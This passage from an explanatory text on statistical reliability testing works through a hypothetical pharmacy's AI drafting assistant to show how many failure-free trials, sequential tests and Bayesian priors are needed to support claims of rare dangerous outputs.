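| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. According to the HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, "rarely" means no more than once a year. The right-hand column is for systems that act more often or all the time.

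### Failures per demand and failures per hour

These two units are easy to confuse. The assistant writes about 4,167 drafts an hour, so at the pharmacy's limit of 10⁻⁴ per draft it would produce a dangerous one about every two and a half hours. That is about 0.42 per hour, roughly 40,000 times the highest rate that level 1 allows in the right-hand column, even though 10⁻⁴ looks like level 3 in the middle column. The assistant is not a safety system in the standard's sense, and staff check its drafts, but a salesperson who called it "level 3" would badly mislead the buyer.

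The unit also determines how long a test takes. To show with 99% confidence that software fails at most once in a million demands, a tester needs 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's team built a test environment that ran a control program 320 times a second on one processor core, so 4.61 million tests would take four hours. To show with the same confidence that software fails at most once in a million hours, the tester needs 4.61 million hours without a failure, or about 526 years.

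### The confidence level and the system under test

The usual confidence levels are 95% and 99%, although Ladkin and Littlewood note that others may suit a particular case. A higher level makes a bad system less likely to pass but requires more tests. The level should therefore depend on how much damage a wrongly accepted system could do, and the parties should agree on it before anyone sees a result.

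The system under test includes everything that can affect its outputs. For the pharmacy, that means the exact version of the language model, the standing instructions it receives with every query, the medicines database it consults, any filter on its drafts, and the sampling settings. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS failed about 8% of the time at a temperature of 0 and about 3% of the time at 0.8. In a calibration run on different prompts, Gemma's failure rate rose from 5.5% at 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. So a bound established at one temperature does not carry over to another.

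Some dependencies are hard to see. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals and assured assessors that the program had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. An AI system that calls outside services can have similar hidden dependencies, so its description should list those services and their versions.

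### Writing the claim as a program

Even a carefully written claim leaves some room for interpretation. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) remove much of it with a programming language in which the claim is a program that runs the test. They call such a claim a *probabilistic specification*. One example is that a response to a prompt from a "distribution of harm-eliciting prompts" is safe with probability at least 0.99.

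Their main worked example concerns conversations of three questions. The programmer first supplies a network of risky questions, with links between questions of similar meaning. The program then works as follows:

1. A command called `estimateProb` sets the confidence level, the number of trials and the statistical method.
2. A command called `sample` draws a question at random, then a second from the questions linked to the first, then a third from those linked to the second, without repeats.
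3. The program puts the three questions to the model in turn, each time including the conversation so far.
4. A judge, which can be another program, labels each reply as safe or unsafe.
5. A command called `toEstimate` records a success only if all three replies were safe.

Lumos repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has enough trials, then calculates a range for the probability of a safe conversation. The three replies in a conversation influence one another, but the trials can still be independent because each whole conversation counts as one trial. Each trial starts from the same initial state. The judge and any other outside tools must not remember earlier trials or change their behaviour during the test, or the trials would no longer be independent and identically distributed.

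The programmer also gives each question a weight, and `sample` draws questions in proportion to their weights. These weights and the links between questions define the distribution of prompts, so an auditor can read the program to see which inputs the result covers. Chaudhary and colleagues used a specification for driving scenes to test Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images. They found with high confidence that it responded safely at most 10% of the time when the vehicle had to turn right in rain.

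Lumos cannot check whether a distribution resembles real use. A network of risky questions is suitable for a stress test, but a bound obtained from it is weak evidence of how the assistant performs for ordinary customers. For the pharmacy, the programmer would replace the network with the logged queries, give each the same weight, and have `toEstimate` record whether the draft was free of dangerous advice. The company would accept the assistant only if the lower end of the calculated range was at least 0.9999.

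### The pharmacy's claim

In full, the company's claim reads: "With 95% confidence, at most 1 in 10,000 drafts by version 3.1 of the assistant contains dangerous advice, when it answers queries drawn from our operational profile." An attached table defines the terms:

| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Failure | A draft that could cause serious injury or death if the customer followed it, including by leaving out a necessary warning |
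| Trial | One draft in reply to one query, in a new session, before staff edit it |
| Operational profile | All queries that customers sent through the website in the four weeks before the test, each with the same chance of selection |
| Tolerated rate | 1 in 10,000 drafts |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| System | Version 3.1, with a fixed language model, standing instructions, medicines database and filter, at a temperature of 0.7 |

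An assistant exactly at the limit would produce ten dangerous drafts on an average day. If failures are independent, it would produce between 4 and 17 on about 39 days out of 40. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues prefer to state reliability as the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure, which is (1 − p)ⁿ for a known failure rate p. At the pharmacy's limit, this chance is 90% for 1,000 drafts but about 1 in 22,000 for a full day's work. A manager who finds a dangerous draft has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the claim is true.

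The company's marketing department might shorten the claim to "Our assistant is 99.99% accurate". This version doesn't specify an operational profile, so a tester could "confirm" it with 10,000 questions about opening hours. Accuracy is also the wrong property to test. A draft that gives the wrong closing time is inaccurate but harmless, while one that states the correct dose of a medicine but omits a deadly interaction with another drug could pass as accurate. The shortened claim also lacks a confidence level, and because it has no version number, the company could keep repeating it after replacing the language model.

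An engineer might instead write, "With 95% confidence, version 3.1 gives dangerous advice at most once in 10,000 hours of operation." This claim includes a confidence level and a version, but the engineer has changed the unit from drafts to hours. The assistant writes nearly 42 million drafts in 10,000 hours, so the new claim is more than 4,000 times as strict as the one the company set out to test. A test designed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 drafts could not support the hourly claim.

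## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

The pharmacy chain claims, with 95% confidence, that at most 1 in 10,000 of its assistant's drafts contains dangerous advice. The smallest test that can support this claim has 29,956 drafts, and the assistant fails if any of them is dangerous. A larger test that allows a few dangerous drafts can support the claim equally well and is less likely to reject a good assistant by chance.

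### Tests that allow no failures

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials do not influence one another. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. In a *zero-failure test*, the tester accepts the system only if this happens, and chooses n so that a system at the tolerated rate p₀ has at most a small chance α of passing. For 95% confidence α is 5%, and for 99% it is 1%. Solving (1 − p₀)ⁿ = α gives

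n = ln α / ln(1 − p₀),

which the tester rounds up to a whole number:

| Tolerated failure rate | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

These numbers assume a fresh input for every trial, because repeated runs on the same few inputs provide less information. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence requires about 54% more tests. Lowering the tolerated failure rate tenfold requires ten times as many tests, so the lowest rates are impractical to verify by testing.

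For small p₀, ln(1 − p₀) is almost exactly −p₀, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so n is about 3/p₀. Equivalently, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, and regulators expect drug companies to use it for side effects not seen in a trial. The guide warns that a trial of 300 patients gives an upper bound of 1% for every side effect that did not occur, including ones that may affect one patient in a million. The trial can rule out only rates above the bound, so the bound is a poor estimate of the true rate.

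Ladkin and Littlewood give the same figures, 3 × 10ˣ trials at 95% confidence for a failure-rate limit of 10⁻ˣ, but apply them only to deterministic programs. The same mathematics holds for systems that sample their outputs, as explained earlier.

Another easy mistake is to count trials in which the failure could not have occurred. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested an automatic checker that wrongly accepted none of 209 deliberately defective cases. The paper concludes that the rate of wrong acceptances is at most 1.8%, and explicitly not that it is zero. An earlier version reported a limit of 1.4% because it divided by all 271 cases in the collection, including 62 that had no defect and so could not be wrongly accepted.

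### When some trials fail

*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received the painkiller methoxyflurane. If none of them had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added comparison groups of patients who had not received it. Testers of AI systems often face a similar problem, because a system whose failure rate is well below its limit may still fail once or twice in a long test.

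The *Clopper–Pearson interval* covers this case. If a tester has seen k failures in n trials, its upper end is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With k = 0, the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = α, the zero-failure test. The upper bound on p is a percentile of the beta distribution, which Excel computes at 95% confidence with BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the matching formula for the lower bound. After 300 trials, the upper bound is 0.99% with no failures, 1.57% with one, 2.08% with two and 2.56% with three.

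Many programs report a two-sided interval by default, and Nazeri and colleagues use this form. It splits α equally between the two ends, so its upper end is higher than the one-sided bound, at 1.22% after 300 clean trials. An acceptance test needs only the upper bound. A tester who used the two-sided interval by mistake would need 368 clean trials instead of 299 for a 1% limit.

To plan a test that allows failures, the tester sets the upper bound equal to p₀ and solves for n. At 95% confidence, the test needs about 4.74/p₀ trials with one failure allowed, 6.30/p₀ with two and 7.75/p₀ with three. For the pharmacy's limit, that is roughly 47,400, 63,000 and 77,500 drafts.

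### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Most published error bars use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution. The formula's upper bound is the observed failure rate, p̂ = k/n, plus a multiple of its standard error, √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). When there are no failures, both terms are zero, so the upper bound is 0% regardless of the number of trials.

The normal formula still gives too low an upper bound when there is one failure. For one failure in 300 trials, its one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.88%, while the exact bound is 1.57%. A tester using the normal formula with a 1% limit would therefore accept the system. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% has one failure or none in 300 trials about 20% of the time, so this tester would accept it about four times as often as the 95% confidence level allows.

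The normal formula assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but the number of failures cannot fall below zero and its distribution has a long upper tail. The formula also estimates the spread from the failures themselves, so a test that has few failures by luck seems more precise than it is. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, rejects the normal formula for this reason. It uses Clopper–Pearson or a similar interval, and bases the number of runs on the claim to be supported. To show that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs, it plans a few hundred runs for each condition.

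### Rejecting a good system

An acceptance test can accept a system whose failure rate is above the limit or reject one whose rate is below it. Manufacturers call the chances of these two errors the *consumer's risk* and the *producer's risk*. The confidence level controls only the consumer's risk. In a zero-failure test with n = 3/p₀, a system with half the allowed failure rate passes only 22% of the time, as in the earlier example with 300 runs, and even one with a tenth of the allowed rate passes only 74% of the time.

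Allowing some failures helps if the tester also adds enough trials to keep the consumer's risk at 5%:

| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes at p₀/2 | Passes at p₀/5 | Passes at p₀/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p₀ | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74/p₀ | 31% | 75% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.30/p₀ | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 3 | 7.75/p₀ | 46% | 93% | 99% |

The first extra trials help most when a system's failure rate is far below the limit. For a system at half the limit, the chance of passing rises slowly as trials are added. Passing it 95% of the time takes about 31.4/p₀ trials with up to 22 failures allowed, more than ten times as many trials as the zero-failure test. It is often easier to improve the system than to run a test long enough to show that it is just good enough.

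### Testing until the result looks good

With a limit of 1%, the exact requirements are 299 trials with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two and 773 with three. A tester who plans for 299 trials and sees one failure may be tempted to run another 174 and apply the rule for one failure. If there is a second failure, the tester can extend the test to 628 trials, and so on.

Each of these rules is valid if the tester chose it before testing. A tester who instead keeps extending the test until the system passes gives it several chances. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes at one of the four stages about 11% of the time, more than twice what the stated confidence allows, and each further extension raises that chance. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chance of at least one wrong conclusion approaches 1 as ordinary evaluations are repeated.

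Waiting for an unbroken run of successes is worse. If a system fails 2% of the time, a tester who keeps going until 300 trials in a row are clean will get there after about 21,000 trials on average, and might then report only the last 300. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses a milder version of this rule to decide when to stop collecting conversations between customers and an AI agent. If the developers can accept that 2% of future conversations will lead to a situation they have not yet seen, they stop after 150 conversations in a row without a new one. The paper acknowledges that the rule of three assumes a fixed n, so its 95% is only approximate when someone applies it after every conversation. (The error is smaller here than in the previous example, because each newly found situation reduces the share still unseen.)

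Testers can have good reason to stop early, since labelling is expensive and another 200 trials are unnecessary for a system that fails five times in the first hundred. To do so, they need a rule that accounts from the start for repeated looks at the results.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised such a rule in the 1940s. The tester chooses two failure rates, a bad one that the test should reject and a good one that it should accept. Suppose these are 10⁻³ and 2 × 10⁻⁴, with a 5% chance of a wrong decision at each rate. After every trial, the tester updates the ratio of the probability of the results so far under the good rate to their probability under the bad rate.

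1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. A clean trial multiplies it by 0.9998/0.999, or about 1.0008.
3. A failure multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, which is one-fifth.
4. The tester accepts the system when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues.

A system that never fails reaches a ratio of 19 after 3,679 trials. Each failure divides the ratio by five, and making up for it takes about 2,011 more trials without a failure. Two failures in the first 340 or so trials are enough to reject the system.

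A fixed-length test with the same two error limits needs about 9,150 trials and allows up to four failures. Wald's test takes about 5,800 trials on average for a system at the good rate and 4,000 for one at the bad rate. Bhardwaj recommends Wald's test for AI agents because every run costs money, and calculates that a fixed-length test needs about 109 runs even to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. Bhardwaj also cites a theorem that no other test with the same error probabilities needs fewer trials on average at either the good or the bad rate.

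The limits of 19 and 1/19 are approximations. An exact calculation shows that this test accepts a system with the bad failure rate 5.1% of the time and rejects one with the good rate 2.9% of the time. A buyer who insists on at most 5% can raise the upper limit from 19 to 20, and a system without failures then passes after 3,743 trials. The test may accept or reject a system whose failure rate is between the two, so the buyer has to be content with either result.

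### Bounds that hold at every stopping time

Testers use Wald's test to choose between two failure rates set in advance. A *confidence sequence* instead gives a new bound on the failure rate after every trial, with a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct. The tester can therefore check the results at any time and stop for any reason, including a good result or running out of budget. Statisticians call such bounds *anytime-valid*.

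The usual explanation is a betting game. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that a system's failure rate is below 1%. After each trial, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(0.01 − f),

where f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.5, a clean trial adds 0.5% and a failure takes away about half. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the gambler makes no profit on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. A gambler who does reach $20 therefore has evidence at the 95% level, whenever that happens.

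With λ = 0.5, reaching $20 takes 601 clean trials, plus about 137 more for each failure. With the largest permitted bet, it takes only 299 clean trials, but a single failure loses all the gambler's money, which makes this game exactly the zero-failure test. Wald's test, with its upper limit raised to 20, is the same kind of game with a bet about 80% as large as the maximum. To get an upper bound on the failure rate, the tester runs the game for every possible rate at once and keeps the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached $20.

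Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, use this game to bound a different quantity, the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure the developer has not seen before. On records of real coding-agent sessions, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. A zero-failure test for a fixed 10% rate needs only 29 trials. Their method needed far more because new kinds of failure kept appearing, and the gambler loses money each time one does. The bound is useful to a developer who can fix known problems, but it does not limit the overall failure rate, because it does not count failures of kinds already seen.

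*CELEUS* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies confidence sequences to ordinary benchmark scores. It first tests the method from *Cer-Eval*, which groups the test questions based on earlier results and then calculates its interval from the same results. In a simulation with a nominal error of 5%, that interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the anytime-valid methods. CELEUS also needs fewer labels because it uses a smaller model to predict the results of questions it has not yet evaluated, and corrects for that model's mistakes. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, it needed 3,242 labels, while a standard anytime-valid method needed 8,144.

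Both figures are for an interval five percentage points wide, which is reasonable for an accuracy score but too wide for rare failures. More labels would not solve the problem, because CELEUS adds an allowance for the difference between its pool of questions and the wider population. For the 115,700 questions in the MMLU pool, this allowance is about 0.44 percentage points in each direction, so the method could not support a limit of 1 in 1,000 even if it evaluated every question and found no failures.

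Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, proposes sequential testing while a system is in use. When a question arrives, the program samples answers one by one, and an automatic checker labels each as valid or not. After n answers, the program calculates a margin,

r = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. If the observed failure rate plus r is within the limit, the program gives the user one further answer. If the rate minus r is above the limit, or the program runs out of samples, it gives no answer. The guarantee concerns q(x) for that one question, whereas an acceptance test concerns p.

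In the experiments, the limit was 40%, δ was 5%, and the program could take up to 40 samples. It accepted all the easy questions and refused all the hard ones, such as questions about future events. However, the reported average of 9.3 samples for easy questions doesn't fit the formula, which requires at least 17 even if every answer is valid. The formula also doesn't quite hold for unlimited sampling, because the error it allows at each doubling of n shrinks only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and these errors add up without bound. With a limit of 10⁻³, the formula would require about 3.4 million clean samples, while the zero-failure test requires 2,995. The formula needs so many because its margin is wide enough for a failure rate near 50% and doesn't narrow when failures are rare.

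### Bounding a rate and measuring it

An acceptance test establishes that a failure rate is below a limit, which can take far fewer runs than measuring the rate. Suppose the true rate p is 10⁻⁵ and someone wants to measure it with a standard error of 10⁻⁶. The standard error over n runs is about √(p/n), so n must be about 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹² = 10⁷. Those ten million runs would produce about 100 failures. Showing that a rate is at most 10⁻⁵ takes about 300,000 runs if none of them fails.

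Estimating a failure rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 observed failures, however rare failures are. Wang and colleagues show that if a tester knows only that a score lies between 0 and 1, the number of tests needed to measure it to within ε grows roughly as 1/ε². Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of tests, whereas halving the failure-rate limit in a zero-failure test only doubles it.

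A zero-failure test needs fewer runs than measuring the failure rate, but it works only for systems whose true rate is well below the limit. A system with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ would almost always fail a zero-failure test for a limit of 10⁻⁵. Measuring the rate is worth the extra runs when a company has to compare two versions or plan how many failures its staff will have to catch. Some estimators reduce the number of runs this takes.

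### The pharmacy's test plan

During development, earlier versions of the assistant produced two dangerous drafts in 100,000. These drafts cannot count towards the test of version 3.1, but they suggest a true rate of about a fifth of the limit. The company expects pharmacists to spend a minute on each draft, and compares three plans on that basis:

| Plan | Drafts | Chance of passing at 2 in 100,000 | Labelling time |
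|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous drafts allowed | 29,956 | 55% | 500 hours |
| Up to three allowed | 78,000 | 93% | 1,300 hours |
| Wald's test, 10⁻⁴ against 2 × 10⁻⁵ | about 58,000 on average | 97% | about 960 hours on average |

The first plan is little better than tossing a coin for an assistant that the company has good reason to think is safe. Wald's test is the most efficient of the three on average, but nobody can say in advance how long it will last, and the company has to book its pharmacists. It therefore chooses the second plan and writes down the procedure before the test starts:

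1. Draw 78,000 queries at random from the four weeks of logs.
2. Run version 3.1 once on each query, in a new session, with the settings in the claim.
3. Have pharmacists label every draft according to the written definition of dangerous advice.
4. Accept the assistant if at most three drafts are dangerous. Reject it if there are four or more.
5. Publish the number of dangerous drafts and the upper bound, whatever the result.

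An assistant exactly at the limit would pass this test 4.8% of the time, and one at twice the limit would pass less than once in 7,000 tests. The pharmacists may stop as soon as they find a fourth dangerous draft, because later drafts could not change the verdict. With an assistant at ten times the limit, they would find the fourth after about 4,000 drafts. They may not stop early to accept an assistant, however few dangerous drafts they have found.

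If there is one dangerous draft in the full 78,000, the company can report an upper bound of about 6 in 100,000, which is lower than it claimed. With three, the bound is 9.9 in 100,000, just inside the limit.

If version 3.1 fails, the developers can correct it and submit version 3.2 for a test with newly drawn queries. Each new version gets another chance to pass by luck. If ten versions all had failure rates exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39%, so the company must also publish how many versions it has tested.

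## Failure rates too low to establish by testing

A zero-failure test at 95% confidence needs about 3/p₀ trials. The pharmacy's limit of 1 in 10,000 drafts requires about 30,000 trials, which is manageable. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours requires about three billion hours of testing. That would take about 342,000 years of continuous operation, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

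In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could get around this problem. They rejected each of the obvious ways to shorten the test.

### More copies and more repairs

Their main example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If its failure rate is constant, it runs for 10¹⁰ hours on average before it fails. Running several copies at once divides the wait by the number of copies:

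| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Life-critical systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. One failure is also weak evidence. To reject only 5% of systems that meet the requirement and accept only about 1% of those ten times worse, testers using Butler and Finelli's test must wait for three failures, which takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

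*Reliability-growth models* extrapolate from a program's improvement as developers repair the bugs that make it fail. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted trend, each repair cuts the probability to about a quarter of its previous value. A program that handles ten inputs a second needs a failure probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the mission requirement, and the trend reaches that level after 23 repairs. But developers can repair a bug only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

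Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that progress slows because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and later bugs are harder to find and less worth finding. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the bugs were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. Littlewood also objects that the latest repair may have introduced a new bug, and the earlier trend does not show whether it did. It is safer to treat a repaired program as new and restart the count from zero.

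Butler and Finelli also reject claims based on several separately written programs, because the calculation requires the programs to fail independently. They see two unattractive options left, accepting a higher failure rate or giving up on measuring it. Neither option implies that very reliable software is impossible. Littlewood points out that some systems have proved extremely reliable in service, although nobody could have shown this by testing them beforehand.

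### An even chance of lasting as long again

In 1993, Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini expressed the same limit another way. If a system has run for t hours without failing, and an assessor knows little else about it, it has about an even chance of running another t hours without failing.

The result comes from Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. Write λ for the failure rate per hour. The derivation has three steps:

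1. The assessor starts with a flat prior, which treats all values of λ from zero upwards as equally plausible.
2. A system with failure rate λ survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). After t clean hours, the updated distribution of λ therefore has density t·e^(−λt).
3. The chance of surviving another s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over this distribution, which is t/(t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half. For a ten-hour mission with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, t must be about 10¹⁰ hours, the same figure Butler and Finelli reached without a prior.

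The exact "one half" depends on the flat prior. A prior proportional to 1/√λ, which gives more weight to low failure rates, would make the chance 71%. With either prior, no one could predict failure-free operation for much longer than the test lasted.

For separate trials, if all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible before testing, the corresponding formula for the chance that the next m trials will be clean after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + m). If the pharmacy's assistant passed the zero-failure test with 29,956 drafts, it would have only a 23% chance of producing the next day's 100,000 drafts without a dangerous one.

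### What prior evidence can add

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. The *beta distribution* is a convenient way to express this knowledge, because updating it requires only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the test produces k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). Its mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). (Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, gave formulas that combine prior assumptions with failure-free tests.)

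Suppose three assessors test the pharmacy's assistant. One has a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). A favourable one has seen good results from earlier versions and uses Beta(1, 20,000), with a mean failure rate of 1 in 20,000. A sceptic uses Beta(2, 2,000), with a mean of 1 in 1,000. The table shows how probable each finds it that the true rate is at most 1 in 10,000:

| Prior | Before testing | After 10,000 clean drafts | After 100,000 clean drafts |
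|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.01% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Favourable | 86% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Sceptical | 2% | 34% | over 99.9% |

The favourable assessor reaches 95% with a third of the drafts that the zero-failure test requires. Unlike a confidence level, this 95% is a probability that the claim is true, though only for someone who accepts the prior. A critic can object that the assessor was 86% sure before the test began, and that the prior counts for as much as 20,000 clean drafts. The flat prior isn't neutral either, since it implies a 99% chance that the assistant's failure rate is above 1 in 100.

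With 100,000 clean drafts, the choice of prior hardly matters, but at very low limits testers can never collect enough data to make it irrelevant. If the limit were 10⁻⁹, a million clean trials would raise the flat-prior assessor's belief in the claim to just 0.1%. To reach 95%, an assessor would need a prior equivalent to about three billion clean trials, supported by evidence from outside the test.

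Littlewood doubts that such evidence exists. Good development practice is necessary, but there is surprisingly little data on how reliable the resulting products are, and such data would describe only the average product. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, experts assessed the software that shuts down the reactor in an emergency. They considered how it had been produced, extensive tests and an automated analysis of the code. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, but the experts agreed that the evidence supported only one in 1,000. A review of the whole plant's safety case then found the weaker figure sufficient.

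### Conservative priors

One reply to the critic is to assume less. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the view that assessors can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, assessors state only the parts of a prior they can justify, then calculate the result for the least favourable prior that fits those parts.

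For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that the assistant's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and have no further opinion. The least favourable prior for a claim of 1 in 10,000 puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 10,000, where a bad system is hardest to detect. After n clean drafts, the probability that the claim is true is at least

0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

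With 10,000 clean drafts, this is 96%. If the assessor had been only 50% sure at the start, it would be 71%, and reaching 95% would take about 32,700 drafts, more than the ordinary zero-failure test. Weak prior evidence therefore does not reduce the number of drafts needed here. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) notes that these extreme priors are cautious ones that fit the evidence, not the assessor's actual beliefs. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, the answer approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

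*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may influence one another. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), allowing for this influence may force a cautious assessor with weak prior evidence to become less confident as successful runs accumulate.

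Suppose, as an extreme case, that the assessor who is 90% sure the system is good cannot rule out that a bad system's results are perfectly correlated, so that if the first draft is safe, all the others in the test will be too. Such a system has a 99.99% chance of a clean test of any length. A good system with independent failures at 1 in 100,000 has only a 37% chance of completing 100,000 drafts without one. A long clean test would therefore make it more likely that the system is bad, and the assessor's confidence would fall to 89% after 10,000 clean drafts and 77% after 100,000. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence that the trials are independent.

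In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider software so simple that it may never fail, and update the probability that it never will as failure-free runs accumulate. The approach does not suit a language model that can sample any token, because softmax gives every possible output, including every dangerous one, a probability above zero.

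### Ranges of priors and HIP-LLM

Another reply is to use many priors and report the range of answers. After 10,000 clean drafts, an assessor who considers all three priors in the table reasonable would report a probability between 34% and 95% for the claim. Statisticians call this *imprecise probability*. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. They allow every prior Beta(a, b) with a and b between 1 and 3, and give a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the average estimate of the chance of heads. The full range is wider, from 0.29 to 0.43, because a can be 1 when b is 3, and vice versa.

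Their method, HIP-LLM, applies this idea to language models. It arranges tasks in a hierarchy of domains and subdomains. In their experiments, coding and reasoning are the domains. Coding contains basic Python problems and data-science problems, and reasoning contains two kinds of reading-comprehension question. The calculation works from the bottom up:

1. Testers count the successes in each subdomain.
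2. Subdomains in the same domain share a prior, so one with few results borrows information from the others. The method treats separate domains as independent.
3. The assessor gives ranges for the domain's expected success rate, for how similar its subdomains are, and for the confidence behind both judgements.
4. The program combines the subdomains, and then the domains, in proportion to their share of use. It repeats this for many priors within the ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

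An assessor might, for instance, expect a success rate between 0.8 and 0.9 in reasoning, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would justify. The output includes the chance of completing the next n tasks without a failure. For the four models in the experiments, the expected chance was roughly 80–87% for one task and fell steeply for longer series. At a fixed success rate of 87%, a model would complete ten tasks in a row 25% of the time.

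The proportions of use can matter more than the priors. GPT-4o correctly answered 91% of one set of reading questions and 55% of a harder set. If the harder set's share of use rose from 10% to 90%, the model's success rate in the domain would fall from about 87% to 59%.

In a simulation with a true success rate of 0.586, HIP-LLM's 90% interval was 0.545 to 0.610 when it had the correct proportions of use. The medians published for ten times the data lie below the published 90% interval, so at least some of those figures must be wrong. All these experiments involve frequent failures. For a failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁶, a wide range of priors would give a wide range of answers unless the testers ran millions of tasks.

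The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. To see what happens otherwise, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model about 300 questions in one continuous session, and the stored conversation grew to around 200 kilobytes. They then represented the effect of memory by raising the success rate on those questions from 0.915 to as much as 0.945, and found that the results shifted smoothly. This shows how the method responds to a different success rate, but it does not test the more serious problem that correlated results contain less information than the same number of independent ones.

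### The conditions for statistical evidence

Prior evidence is useful only if the tests themselves are sound. Ladkin and Littlewood cite anecdotal evidence from safety assessors that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating records and read off a safety level. They say this generally won't work, because the records do not meet the conditions of the mathematics:

- Each trial must be independent of earlier ones and start from a known state.
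- The probability of failure must stay constant.
- The inputs must have the same distribution as in future use.
- The testers must detect every failure, including any that another fault hides, and must raise no false alarms.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings may affect the results.
- The program must be deterministic.

Restarting a system may not return it to a known starting state. Linux, for example, deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup as a source of random numbers, so a restart does not fully separate one run from the next. A program may still use memory within a trial, as reactor protection systems do, provided it returns to its initial state afterwards.

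A language model that answers one question in a new session can meet the condition on starting states, and the arithmetic applies even if the model is not deterministic. The failure probability stays constant only if the model's version and settings do not change. Detecting every failure is much harder when a question has many acceptable answers.

### What differs for language models

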